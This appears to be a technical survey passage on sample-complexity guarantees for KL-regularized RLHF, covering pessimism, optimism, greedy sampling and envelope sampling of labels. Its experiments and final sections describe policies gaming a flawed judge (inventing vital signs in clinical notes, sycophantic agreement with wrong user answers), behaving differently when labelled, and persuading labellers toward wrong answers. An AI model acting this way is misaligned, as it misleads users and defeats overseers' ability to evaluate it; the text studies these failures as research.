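The left-hand side is also at most range · TV, where range is the distance between the largest and smallest error for the prompt. The distance TV is therefore at most range/(4 · beta). Since the regularized gap is no larger than the left-hand side,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ range²/(4 · beta).

The path bound is twice as tight, but this argument from strong convexity carries over to other penalties.

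The range is hard to control because it includes responses that nobody has labelled. Zhao, Ye and colleagues therefore use the mean squared error under a policy on the path between π̂ and π*. If the labelled data cover every such policy with an error ratio of at most D², the gap is at most of order D² · log N/(beta · n). The sample complexity of reaching a gap of epsilon is therefore at most of order D² · log N/(beta · epsilon).

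Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, so coverage is not a problem. Their true rewards are nearly equal, and people compare them n times. The estimated reward difference then has a standard error of about 2/√n. An error of e in this difference lowers the regularized value by about e²/(8 · beta), so the expected gap from the optimum is about 1/(2 · beta · n). At beta = 0.1, the gap is about 0.001 with 5,000 comparisons and 0.0005 with 10,000.

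### The data that any method needs

Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learning from comparisons. For any beta below 1/4, any epsilon below 1/256 and any learning method, there is a problem on which the method needs at least of order

min( log N/(beta · epsilon), log N/epsilon² )

comparisons to reach a regularized gap of epsilon. The fast rate applies when epsilon is smaller than beta. When beta is smaller than epsilon, the penalty is too weak to help and the usual rate returns.

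In the two-response case, if the standard error of 2/√n is well above beta, the learned policy nearly always gives whichever response has the higher score. When the scores rank the responses wrongly, the policy loses the whole reward difference, which can be about as large as the standard error. Once the standard error is well below beta, a wrong ranking shifts the probabilities only slightly. The change happens around n = 4/beta², which is 400 comparisons at beta = 0.1 and 4 million at beta = 0.001.

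The factor log N reflects how many separate things there are to learn. With S unrelated prompts and two possible reward functions for each, N is 2^S, so log N is proportional to S. Each prompt needs its own comparisons.

This lower bound has no coverage factor. The 2026 version of *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* supplies one. In it, Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that any method working from a fixed data set can need

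C · min( log N/(beta · epsilon), log N/epsilon² )

samples, up to a constant, where C is the density ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. If the best response makes up only a fraction 1/C of the data, most of the data say nothing about its reward. The KL penalty improves the dependence on epsilon but can't replace this missing information.

### A fast rate with single-policy coverage

The upper bound of Zhao, Ye and colleagues requires data that cover all candidate policies. They reduce the amount of data this requires by collecting some of it from an intermediate policy, which developers with a fixed data set can't do. Zhao, Ji and colleagues remove the requirement with a pessimistic algorithm called KL-PCB.

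KL-PCB first fits a reward function to the data. It then subtracts a penalty Γ(x, y) = w · D(x, y), where w² is of order log N/n and D² is the error ratio, and returns the Gibbs policy for the penalized reward. With linear rewards, this penalty is nearly the same as the response penalty of Xiong and colleagues, so most of the improvement comes from the proof. The main theorem assumes that people rate single responses, and an extension uses a slightly different error ratio to cover comparisons.

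The theorem gives a sample complexity of order

D*² · log N/(beta · epsilon),

where D*² is the average of D²(x, y) over the optimal policy's responses. In the example of the rare bad response at beta = 0.1, the largest error ratio is 999, but D*² is only about 0.001, because the optimal policy almost never gives the bad response.

The exact path formula leads to a short proof. Recall that the path of policies π_t runs from the learned policy at t = 0 to the optimal policy at t = 1. As t increases, the mean squared error under π_t changes at the rate

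d/dt E_t[Δ²] = −Cov_t(Δ², Δ)/beta.

With a pessimistic score, Δ is never positive, so Δ² falls as Δ rises and the covariance cannot be positive. The mean squared error therefore never decreases along the path, and it is largest under π*. Putting this into the path bound gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(2 · beta)) · E_π*[Δ²] ≤ (2/beta) · E_π*[Γ²].

The last step holds because the pessimistic score is at most 2Γ below the true reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove the first inequality with 1/beta instead of 1/(2 · beta). Without pessimism, the mean squared error can be largest at any policy on the path, so the data would have to cover all of them.

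The squared bound is useful only when the errors are small. In the earlier calculation, where a penalty of 2 hides a rare but excellent response, the regularized loss is 0.31 at beta = 0.1, while the squared bound is 19. In such cases, the simpler bound E_π*[−Δ], which is 1.9 here, is tighter, though still loose.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out when each kind of bound applies. They consider S prompts with A possible responses each, rewards that share no features, and noisy ratings of single responses. A version of KL-PCB with a penalty based on how often each response appears then has a regularized gap of at most

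min( S · A · C/(beta · n), √(S · A · C/n) ),

up to logarithmic factors. The squared penalty for a response is inversely proportional to its count in the data. Averaging it over the optimal policy's responses adds up S · A terms, each at most C/n. The squared bound then gives the first expression and the simpler bound gives the second.

They also prove lower bounds that match both expressions up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can do much better in the worst case. The fast rate starts at n = S · A · C/beta², where both expressions equal beta. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses per prompt and C = 2, that is about 20,000 ratings for beta = 1 and 2 million for beta = 0.1. With fewer than roughly S · A · C ratings, no method can guarantee more than a slight improvement on the worst possible gap.

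The number of responses, A, matters for different reasons under strong and weak penalties. Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy gives many responses substantial probability, so the learner must estimate all their rewards, and the losses from separate errors add up. Under a weak penalty, the hard problems have several equally good responses. The regularized optimal policy spreads its probability over all of them, which keeps C small even though the learner still has many bad responses to rule out. Earlier lower bounds lack this factor because they used problems with only two responses.

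### Maximum likelihood without pessimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues show that a rate of 1/epsilon is possible from a fixed data set without pessimism. Their method, which they call greedy sampling, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the Gibbs policy for that reward, so it avoids the confidence widths that pessimism requires.

The guarantee rests on the limit of exp(1/beta) on how far a Gibbs policy can move from the reference when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof of this limit is short. For every response, exp(r(x, y)/beta) lies between 1 and exp(1/beta). The normalizing constant Z(x) is the average of this quantity over the reference policy's responses, so it lies between the same limits. Dividing one by the other gives

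exp(−1/beta) ≤ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/beta)/Z(x) ≤ exp(1/beta).

Every policy on the path from π̂ to π* is a Gibbs policy for a reward between 0 and 1, because r_t is an average of two such rewards. Data from the reference policy therefore cover the whole path with a density ratio of at most exp(1/beta). Maximum-likelihood fitting bounds the expected squared error on the reference policy's responses, so the expected squared error under any policy on the path is at most exp(1/beta) times that bound.

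For Bradley-Terry preferences and a finite class of N reward functions, their theorem guarantees a regularized gap of at most epsilon with

n ≥ (6/beta) · exp(2/beta + 1) · C_data · log(N/δ)/epsilon

comparisons. C_data measures how well the compared pairs cover pairs from the reference policy, and equals 1 if the responses come from that policy. The last column of the table takes C_data = 1, epsilon = 0.01 and log(N/δ) = 10, which corresponds to about 1,100 candidate reward functions at δ = 5%.

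| beta | Largest density ratio, exp(1/beta) | (6/beta) · exp(2/beta + 1) | Comparisons required by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 120 | 120,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 79 billion | 79 trillion |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.7 × 10²² |

The guarantee is informative at beta = 1 but useless at the values developers used for summarization in the early RLHF experiments. The simulations all use beta = 1, so they don't test this weakness. According to Ji and colleagues, dropping pessimism makes the dependence on the strength of optimization exponentially worse.

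Part of this data requirement is an artifact of the proof. The path bound uses the variance of the error for single responses, so the density ratio appears only once. This replaces exp(2/beta) with exp(1/beta) and cuts the requirement at beta = 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000, though it would still be in the billions.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A variant of the rare bad response example shows that maximum likelihood can't avoid it altogether. If the true reward is 1 for good responses and 0 for the bad one, and the only other candidate reverses these values, the two candidates agree on every comparison between good responses. When no comparison includes the bad response, they have the same likelihood, and fitting can select the wrong one.

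Suppose the reference policy gives the bad response with probability exp(−1/beta). The policy learned from the wrong candidate gives it about half the time, which lowers true reward by 0.5. For an even chance that the data include the bad response, developers would need about 7,600 comparisons at beta = 0.1 and about 170 million at beta = 0.05. Yet the data cover the optimal policy almost perfectly, and a policy learned from a sufficiently pessimistic score would avoid the bad response.

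The same method works for general preferences, which may contain cycles. Without a true reward, the target is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent, with a KL penalty on both. This equilibrium policy is again a Gibbs policy, and it scores each response by the probability that people prefer it to one drawn from the equilibrium policy itself. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the limit on the density ratio still holds. Wu and colleagues obtain the first 1/epsilon rate for this setting, but the factor multiplying log(N/δ)/epsilon is about 95,000 even at beta = 1, and it grows as exp(8/beta) as beta shrinks.

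### What happens to the true reward

All these fast rates concern the regularized value. To see what they imply for the true reward, let π be a comparison policy whose KL divergence from the reference is K. Recall that the raw gap against π is at most the regularized gap plus beta · K. Developers who want a raw gap of epsilon can split it evenly, choosing beta = epsilon/(2K) and collecting enough data for a regularized gap of epsilon/2. The pessimistic sample complexity then becomes, up to a constant,

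D*² · log N/(beta · epsilon/2) = 4 · K · D*² · log N/epsilon².

The number of comparisons again depends on 1/epsilon², now with an extra factor of K. If the comparison policy restricts the reference to good responses with a total probability of 0.1, K is 2.3. Reaching a raw gap of 0.1 then requires a beta of 0.022 and about 920 · D*² · log N comparisons. For the single 100-token response considered earlier, K is 51, beta is 0.001 and about 20,000 · D*² · log N comparisons are needed.

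When K exceeds 1, this route gives a worse bound than ignoring the fast rate. The required beta is then smaller than the target of epsilon/2, and the penalty no longer speeds up learning when beta is that small. The older pessimistic analysis gives a bound of order 1/epsilon² without the factor K. It also requires coverage only of the chosen comparison policy, whereas D*² concerns coverage of the regularized optimum. As beta falls, that optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses, which the data may cover poorly.

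Maximum likelihood without pessimism fares much worse. With K = log 10 and a raw gap of 0.1, the density-ratio limit exp(1/beta) is 10²⁰.

Keeping beta fixed and comparing with the Gibbs policy for the true reward does not restore the fast rate either. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' average true rewards differ by at most

√( regularized gap/(2 · beta) )

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the regularized gap falls as 1/n, this bound falls as 1/√n. At beta = 0.1, a regularized gap of 0.001 guarantees only that the true rewards differ by at most 0.07.

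Zhao, Ji and colleagues note that maximizing reward without a penalty takes at least on the order of 1/epsilon² samples, so a better proof could not in general bring the sample complexity for the raw gap down to 1/epsilon. The 1/epsilon rate is valuable if developers want the policy to stay near the reference for its own sake, for example to keep its variety or its other skills. If they use the penalty only to protect against errors in the reward model, they care about the true reward, and the 1/epsilon rate does not reduce the data they need.

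### Other penalties with fast rates

Other penalties also have the curvature needed for a squared-error bound. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for every penalty that is strongly convex in the policy. The paper assumes that the preference between two responses depends on the product of their features with an unknown matrix, a model that allows cyclic preferences. The proof resembles the argument from Pinsker's inequality. The gap is at most the estimation error times the distance between the learned policy and its strongest opponent, and strong convexity bounds that distance by the square root of the gap. Solving for the gap gives a bound in terms of the squared error. The paper requires the available responses to cover all directions of the feature space, and it uses the bound to prove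 that regret grows slowly in online learning.

The choice of penalty still affects how much coverage the data must have. Many penalties are an f-divergence multiplied by beta, written beta · E_ref[f(u)], where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the density ratio and f is convex. At the optimum, u increases with a response's reward at the rate 1/(beta · f″(u)) if the normalizing constant stays fixed. The table gives this rate and the upper bounds on sample complexity for learning from a fixed data set.

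| Penalty | f(u) | Rate at which u rises with reward | Sample complexity, up to logarithmic factors | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | u · log u | u/beta | D*² · log N/(beta · epsilon) | Yes |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 | 1/beta | log N/(beta · epsilon) | No |
| Forward KL | −log u | u²/beta | C · D*² · log N/(beta · epsilon) | Yes |

Under the KL penalty, the density ratio (a response's probability under the learned policy divided by its probability under the reference policy) grows exponentially with the response's score, so an error in the score of a rare response can make the policy choose it most of the time. Under the chi-squared penalty, the ratio grows only linearly. In the example of the rare bad response at beta = 0.1, the learned policy gives the bad response 1.1% of the time under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 96% under the KL penalty.

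Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove the chi-squared result for any f whose second derivative is at least some positive constant α, with a sample complexity of order log N/(α · beta · epsilon). Their bound on the gap uses only the squared error under the reference policy, so it contains no coverage factor. They also prove a matching lower bound. The result does not cover KL, because its second derivative, 1/u, approaches zero as the density ratio u grows. In their simulations, poorer coverage consistently increased the gap under KL but made little difference under chi-squared once the sample was large enough.

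Forward KL uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. Earlier work had proved only a 1/epsilon² sample bound for it. Zhao and colleagues' forward-KL paper improves this to 1/epsilon, using pessimism and assuming single-policy coverage. It also shows that the 1/epsilon² rate returns when the penalty is weak, as it does for ordinary KL.

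For online learning, Wu, Shi and colleagues prove fast rates for a family of divergences that includes KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon, and the sum of KL and chi-squared. Their bounds contain the largest value of 1/(u · f″(u)), which is 1 for KL, below 1 for the sum of KL and chi-squared, and as large as the density ratio for forward KL. Their conditions exclude chi-squared on its own because its optimal policy can give some responses zero probability.

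The coverage factor that disappears under chi-squared regularization returns when performance is measured by true reward. The earlier comparison policy, which restricts the reference to good responses with total probability 1/C, has a chi-squared penalty of beta · (C − 1)/2 but a KL penalty of only beta · log C. At C = 10, the multipliers of beta are 4.5 and 2.3. At C = 1,000, they are about 500 and 6.9. Splitting the raw gap as before gives a sample complexity of order 2 · (C − 1) · log N/epsilon² under chi-squared, which grows in proportion to C and has the slow 1/epsilon² rate.

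## Collecting new comparisons during training

The guarantees so far mostly concern a fixed data set. Developers can also collect new human comparisons of responses from the policy in training, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Xiong and colleagues report that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated this cycle weekly.

In the example of the rare bad response, new labels correct the reward model quickly. At beta = 0.1, the learned policy gives the bad response 96% of the time, so nearly every comparison of its response with a reference response includes the bad one. About 20 such comparisons provide as much information about the bad response as 10,000 comparisons between reference responses. Comparing two responses from the learned policy is less efficient because only 8% of those pairs contain one good and one bad response. Developers would need about 240 of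 those pairs to get the same information.

New labels help much less with underrated responses. If the rare response were excellent but the reward model scored it like all the others, the learned policy would give it 0.1% of the time, as often as the reference does. Optimization makes labellers more likely to see responses that the reward model overrates, but it doesn't bring up the underrated ones. Theorists disagree about whether an algorithm has to search for them.

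### A main policy and an enhancer

Xiong and colleagues use a second policy to search for new comparisons. In each round, the main policy is the Gibbs policy for the reward fitted by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far. It supplies one response in each pair, and the second policy, called the enhancer, supplies the other. The enhancer's own quality does not matter because the guarantee covers only the main policy.

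For linear rewards, let

u(π) = w · ‖φ(π) − φ(π_main)‖

be the uncertainty about how much more reward a policy π earns than the main policy, with the norm and width from their pessimistic method. The enhancer is the policy with the largest u(π) among those satisfying

beta · KL(π ‖ π_main) ≤ u(π).

This condition limits how far the enhancer moves from the main policy to the amount of information that the move can bring.

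The optimal policy always meets the condition, with high probability. Since π* is optimal, the decomposition of the loss gives

0 ≤ J(π*) − J(π_main) ≤ u(π*) − beta · KL(π* ‖ π_main).

The uncertainty for the enhancer is therefore at least as large as for π*, and the main policy's gap is at most the enhancer's uncertainty. Whenever that uncertainty is large, the new comparisons cover a direction of the feature space that earlier ones missed. With d features, this can happen only about d · log T times in T rounds. After enough rounds, the uncertainty must have been small in at least one of them, and the main policy from that round was close to optimal.

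The theorem assumes a linear true reward but requires no initial data. It uses about T = d · log T rounds of d/(γ² · epsilon²) comparisons each, for a total of order d²/(γ² · epsilon²), up to logarithmic factors. With ten features, B = 1 and epsilon = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this means 36 rounds of 26,000 comparisons. With 4,096 features, it means about 44,000 rounds, which would take more than 800 years at one round a week. The theorem guarantees only that some round produces a good policy, so developers have to identify it on a validation set.

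If the initial data cover the optimal policy relative to the reference policy, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic when the old and new data sets are of similar size, as in the Llama 2 project, which started with 1.5 million comparisons and added 1.4 million.

Developers can't compute u(π) for a neural network, so they use substitutes for the enhancer. The Claude team paired checkpoints from different stages of training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of n responses from the main policy. The enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy is then at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 nats for n = 8. None of these substitutes measures uncertainty, so the theorem does not cover them.

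### Two stages of sampling

Zhao and colleagues prove that changing the sampling policy once can be enough, without any search for uncertain responses. Developers first collect m comparisons of reference responses, fit a reward model and compute its Gibbs policy. They then collect n comparisons of responses from this intermediate policy, refit the reward model on both data sets and return the new Gibbs policy. A regularized gap of order epsilon requires

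m of order exp(B) · D² · log(N/δ)/beta² and n of order exp(B) · log(N/δ)/(beta · epsilon),

where D² is the error ratio for the worst response.

The first stage makes the reward model accurate to within beta on every response, up to a constant shift for each prompt. Errors this small change a Gibbs policy's probabilities by at most a constant factor. Every policy on the path from the final learned policy to the optimal one therefore has a density ratio of at most e⁴ (about 55) to the intermediate policy. The second data set then covers the whole path, and the variance bound applies without D².

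In a single stage, by contrast, D² multiplies the term that contains epsilon. The table compares the two bounds for D² = 1,000 and beta = 0.1, in multiples of exp(B) · log(N/δ), ignoring constants.

| Target gap epsilon | One stage, D²/(beta · epsilon) | Two stages, D²/beta² + 1/(beta · epsilon) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 101,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 million | 110,000 |

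The second stage saves data only when the target gap is well below beta. Coverage still largely determines how many comparisons are needed, and the first stage can be wasteful. In the example of the rare bad response, estimating that response's reward to within 0.1 takes about 510 comparisons that include it, which means collecting about 255,000 comparisons of reference responses. Yet a policy trained on a reward model that overrates the bad response would produce it almost immediately, and people would see it.

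The bound also depends on which measure of coverage the theorem uses. If developers know only C, the largest density ratio among policies within a KL divergence of 2B/beta from the reference, the bound is again a product, of order exp(B) · C · log(N/δ)/(beta · epsilon). Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the bound can be a sum in that case.

### Optimism and logarithmic regret

Optimism does without a coverage condition by raising the score of a response when the data say little about it. If the response is bad, people's labels correct the score, and if it is good, the policy has found it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea in an algorithm called KL-UCB. In each round, the policy answers one prompt, a person rates the answer, and least squares gives a new reward estimate. The next policy is the Gibbs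 policy for that estimate plus a bonus

b(x, y) = min(1, w · U(x, y)).

Here U is the largest value of a ratio over all pairs of reward functions in the class. The numerator is the difference between the two functions on the new response. The denominator is the square root of the total of a small constant and their squared differences on the responses rated so far. U is high when functions that give similar values on the rated responses can still give different values on the new one.

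The proof mirrors the one for pessimism. With an optimistic score, Δ is never negative, so Δ² rises with Δ and the mean squared error never increases along the path from the learned policy to the optimal policy. It is largest under the learned policy, where it is at most 4 · E_π̂[b²], so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (2/beta) · E_π̂[b²].

Pessimism requires data that cover the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance, whereas optimism requires data that cover the current policy, which the algorithm collects as it trains.

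Adding up the rounds gives a regret of order

d_E · log(N · T/δ)/beta,

where T is the number of rounds and d_E is the eluder dimension, the largest total that min(1, U²) can reach in T rounds. It measures how often new responses can reveal differences that earlier data did not. Earlier analyses added up the bonuses themselves instead of their squares, which gives regret of order √T. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, √T grows tenfold, while log T grows by half.

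For linear rewards, d_E and log N both grow as d · log T, so the regret bound is of order d² · (log T)²/beta. With ten features, beta = 0.1 and a million ratings, the bound on the average gap is about 0.19, ignoring constants. The bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, realizability and an exact Gibbs policy in every round. It also assumes people rate single responses. The paper says the method extends readily to comparisons but doesn't prove it.

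### Bonuses that cancel

XPO, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, avoids calculating U for a neural network by adding one term to the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) + κ · E_ref[log π(y|x)],

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. This is the supervised term from pessimistic DPO with its sign reversed. It lowers the probability of the reference policy's usual responses and leaves more for others. In the comparison of methods by Zhao and colleagues, XPO's sample complexity is of order d · log N/epsilon², up to logarithmic factors, with d again measuring the complexity of the function class. It requires no coverage condition, but it lacks the faster 1/epsilon rate.

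*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) identifies a gap in the theoretical argument for such bonuses. Several papers motivate the bonus by fitting the reward model to the comparisons while favoring reward models under which the best policy has a high value, max_π J(π). Li and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, this bonus does not change the set of resulting policies.

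Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding a constant to every response's reward raises the best achievable value by the same constant without changing the Gibbs policy. Adding a constant can therefore produce a bonus of any size, so the bonus doesn't favor one policy over another.

Subtracting a baseline policy's average reward removes this freedom, as in the derivation of DPO with a supervised loss. If the baseline is the reference policy, the best achievable value becomes beta · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which depends on the policy. The bonus that XPO uses in practice equals this value up to a constant factor and a term that does not depend on π. The cancellation therefore undermines one justification for these bonuses but not XPO's training loss. Li and colleagues classify that loss as a special case of their own working bonus.

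They consider a bonus optimistic if it favors responses that the data-collecting policies rarely gave, and in practice they judge rarity by the reference policy's probabilities. Rarity is a crude measure of uncertainty, because nonsense is rare and a reward model may already score it correctly.

In their experiments, the benefit of a bonus depended on the task. After three rounds of training on general prompts, a Mistral model's win rate against its starting version was 78.4% with plain DPO, 79.7% with XPO and up to 81.0% with their bonuses. A Llama model did slightly worse with XPO than with plain DPO (72.4% against 73.1%) and reached 75.0% with the best of their bonuses.

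The gain was larger when training used 12,000 math problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Averaged over three test sets, the model trained with DPO solved 56.9% of problems within 16 attempts, while models trained with the bonuses solved 61.9% to 62.8%. Exploration should help most in this case, because correct answers are rare under the reference policy.

### Greedy sampling

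Wu and colleagues argue that exploration needs no bonus. In each round of their online method, people compare a response from the current Gibbs policy with one from the reference policy, and the next policy is the Gibbs policy for the refitted reward. For Bradley-Terry preferences and a finite class of N reward functions with values between 0 and 1, the regret is of order

exp(1/beta) · d_E · log(N · T/δ),

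with d_E now defined for reward differences within pairs. They prove a bound of the same form for general preferences.

The reference responses make this possible. No Gibbs policy can make a response more than exp(1/beta) times as likely as the reference policy does, so continuing to collect reference responses eventually covers every Gibbs policy. The regret excludes these responses. Including them would make it grow in proportion to T, because the reference policy never improves.

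The greedy method has the same dependence on T as optimism but a much worse dependence on beta. For example, suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and all others have 0, and the reference policy gives the good response with probability exp(−1/beta). The optimal policy would give it half the time. A second candidate reward function scores every response 0 and fits the data as well as the true one until the good response appears in a comparison. If ties go to the wrong candidate, the greedy policy remains the reference policy until then, which takes about 11,000 rounds at beta = 0.1 and 240 million at beta = 0.05. An optimistic bonus of 1 for the good response would lead the policy to try it about half the time from the start.

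According to Li and colleagues, Xie and colleagues had already shown that learning without deliberate exploration can require a number of samples exponential in 1/beta. In Wu and colleagues' simulations at beta = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism.

### Bounded regret under a reward gap

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a different kind of total regret can stay bounded over any number of rounds. This regret is the true reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest. It excludes losses from the randomized policy that collects the data. The loss per round drops to zero once the reward model ranks the best response first, even if its other scores are still inaccurate.

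The theorem assumes realizability, a compact class of continuous reward functions, and a minimum gap between the best and second-best responses. The gap must hold for every function in the class, not just the true reward. Two functions that differ everywhere by less than half the gap must therefore have the same top response. In a class whose members can change continuously into one another, every function has the same top response, leaving nothing to learn. A linear model whose weights can vary freely around zero violates the gap condition because zero weights give every response the same reward. The theorem is useful only for classes that consist of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate reward functions.

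For pairwise comparisons, the bound on total regret is

Δ_max · (1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(exp(c) − 1)), where c = g² · exp(−8B/beta)/(128 · (log 2 + 2B)²).

Δ_max is the largest possible loss in one round, N is a covering number, and B bounds the size of the rewards after they are centered at zero under the reference policy. The quantity g is the smallest average log-likelihood advantage, on comparisons of reference responses, of the true reward over any candidate with harmful errors in its top responses. With B = 0.5 and g = 0.1, the bound is more than 3 million times Δ_max at beta = 1 and about 10²² times Δ_max at beta = 0.1.

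Kang's simulation did far better than the bound guarantees. With six possible responses and beta between 1/3 and 1, total regret leveled off after about 100 rounds. Kang searched for a problem with a minimum gap of at least 0.2, and the true reward in the one used had a gap of 0.27, but the fitted class did not satisfy the gap condition.

### Choosing labels before the final optimization

Repeated rounds of labelling and training are expensive. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider developers who have a cheap judge, such as a language model that scores answers, and can afford one batch of expert labels to correct that judge before the final optimization. Their method, envelope sampling, chooses which responses the experts should label.

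Labelling only responses from the policy optimized against the judge can miss some of the judge's errors. Suppose two bad responses each have probability 0.001 under the reference policy, and the judge scores the first at 1, the second at 0.7, and good responses at 0. At beta = 0.1, the optimized policy gives the first response 91% of the time and the second 4.5%. A batch of 20 sampled responses has a 39% chance of not including the second. If developers then correct only the first response's score, the next policy gives the second response 52% of the time.

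Envelope sampling starts from a class of rewards that could plausibly be the true reward or the corrected judge. Each reward in the class has a Gibbs policy, and the envelope of a response is the highest probability that any of these policies assigns to it. Experts label responses drawn in proportion to the envelope, which minimizes the worst-case coverage factor in the variance bound. For a labelling distribution ρ, this factor is the smallest C such that the envelope is at most C · ρ(y) for every response y. Summing this inequality over all responses shows that C is at least the sum of the envelope, and sampling in proportion to the envelope attains that minimum.

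The class used in practice contains the judge plus any correction with variance at most M² under the judge-optimized policy and range at most S. A response with probability s under that policy then has envelope

s/(s + (1 − s) · exp(−σ/beta)), where σ = min(M/√(s · (1 − s)), S).

With M = 0.5, S = 1, and good responses treated as one output, the envelope gives each of the example's three outputs a third of the labels. A batch of 20 then almost always includes the second bad response. Developers can sample from the envelope by drawing responses from the judge-optimized policy and rejecting some of the common ones, or by fine-tuning with a bonus.

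The reweighting has less effect on long responses. If nearly every response has a probability far below exp(−S/beta), the formula multiplies all of them by about the same factor, so the envelope is almost the same as the judge-optimized policy. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.6 is in this range unless S/beta is around 51 or more.

### How many labels envelope sampling requires

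The label-complexity theorem generalizes the rare bad response to K bad outputs, which share a total probability p under the reference policy. The judge overrates all of them equally, and each label corrects the score of one output exactly, without affecting the others. If optimization is strong enough, the theorem gives three results that hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- With labels from the reference policy, errors remain if the number of labels is at most (K/(2p)) · log(K/(8 · log(1/δ))).
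- With labels from the envelope, 2(K + 1) · log(K/δ) labels correct every bad output.
- With any labelling distribution, errors remain if the number of labels is at most (K/2) · log(K/(8 · log(1/δ))).

For K = 1,000, p = 0.001 and δ = 5%, sampling from the reference policy fails with up to about 1.9 million labels, while sampling from the envelope succeeds with about 20,000. No distribution succeeds with fewer than about 1,900. The proof treats labelling as a coupon-collector problem, in which most of the effort goes into finding the last few outputs. A real reward model generalizes from one response to another, so it might need fewer labels, but it might also spread a mistaken correction to other responses.

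### The clinical-note and sycophancy experiments

In the clinical experiment, a Qwen3-4B model wrote notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored their completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for an expert and labelled eight notes, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The team then trained the note-writing model with DPO, using three random seeds.

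| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, labels from the base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models scored higher with the original judge, so its score would not have revealed the problem. Their quality differed by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope labels prevented most of the damage but raised quality only 0.007 above the untrained model's. No physicians checked the notes.

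The sycophancy experiment isolates the choice of labels by calculating the Gibbs policy exactly. A Qwen3.8-27B model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing for this reward at beta = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

After 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% after the same number of labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Collecting labels for all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. The ratio, about 31, is close to 1/0.031, as the theorem predicts. With so few possible answers, developers could have listed and labelled them all, which is impossible for free-form text.

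### When the policy influences its own reward model

Alignment collapse is a failure of repeated RLHF in which the policy influences the data used to retrain its reward model. The regret bounds allow the current policy to determine which responses people see, so this influence alone doesn't invalidate them. But the proofs require the algorithm to keep all its data and to take the labelled responses from the policies the theorem specifies. Given those responses, each label must follow the same true preferences.

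The example of the rare bad response shows why old data matter. Suppose developers draw both responses from the current policy and refit the reward model only on the latest comparisons. In the first round, the policy often gives the bad response, and people's labels correct its score. The next policy practically never gives it, so the next data set contains no evidence against it. If the reward model then returns to its original error, the policy starts giving the bad response again. The regularized gap alternates between 1.60 and nearly zero, so regret grows by an average of 0.8 per round. The algorithms of Xiong, Zhao, Wu and their colleagues avoid this cycle by fitting all comparisons collected so far.

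The bounds also fail if training makes the policy behave differently when people label its responses. KL-UCB bounds each round's loss by the squared error on the current policy's responses, and ratings of those responses reduce that error. If a policy gives the bad response 0.1% of the time on labelled prompts and 96% of the time elsewhere, the ratings provide little information about the responses that cause the loss. A Gibbs policy for the current scores can't behave this way if labelled prompts come from the same distribution as the others. Training that rewards a policy for its scores in later rounds could produce such behavior, because an overrated response keeps its high score if labellers don't see it.

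Finally, a policy can change the labels, for example by learning a style that persuades people to prefer wrong answers. The preferences then no longer reflect the true reward, so the algorithm can have low regret by the labellers' standard while its regret in true reward grows linearly with the number of rounds.

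## When a KL penalty is too weak

Most guarantees for KL-regularized training assume that the learned policy is the exact Gibbs policy for some estimated reward. Developers seldom know how close training came to that policy, but they can estimate the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference using a sample of its responses. They can do this whether they trained with PPO or DPO, and with or without a KL penalty.

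### What a measured distance guarantees

For any policy π, the true gain in average reward over the reference policy is

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = (E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂]) − (E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ]).

The first bracket is the gain that the reward model predicts. The second is the change in the reward model's average error, which measures how much of the predicted gain is false. A bound on this change depends on what developers know about the errors.

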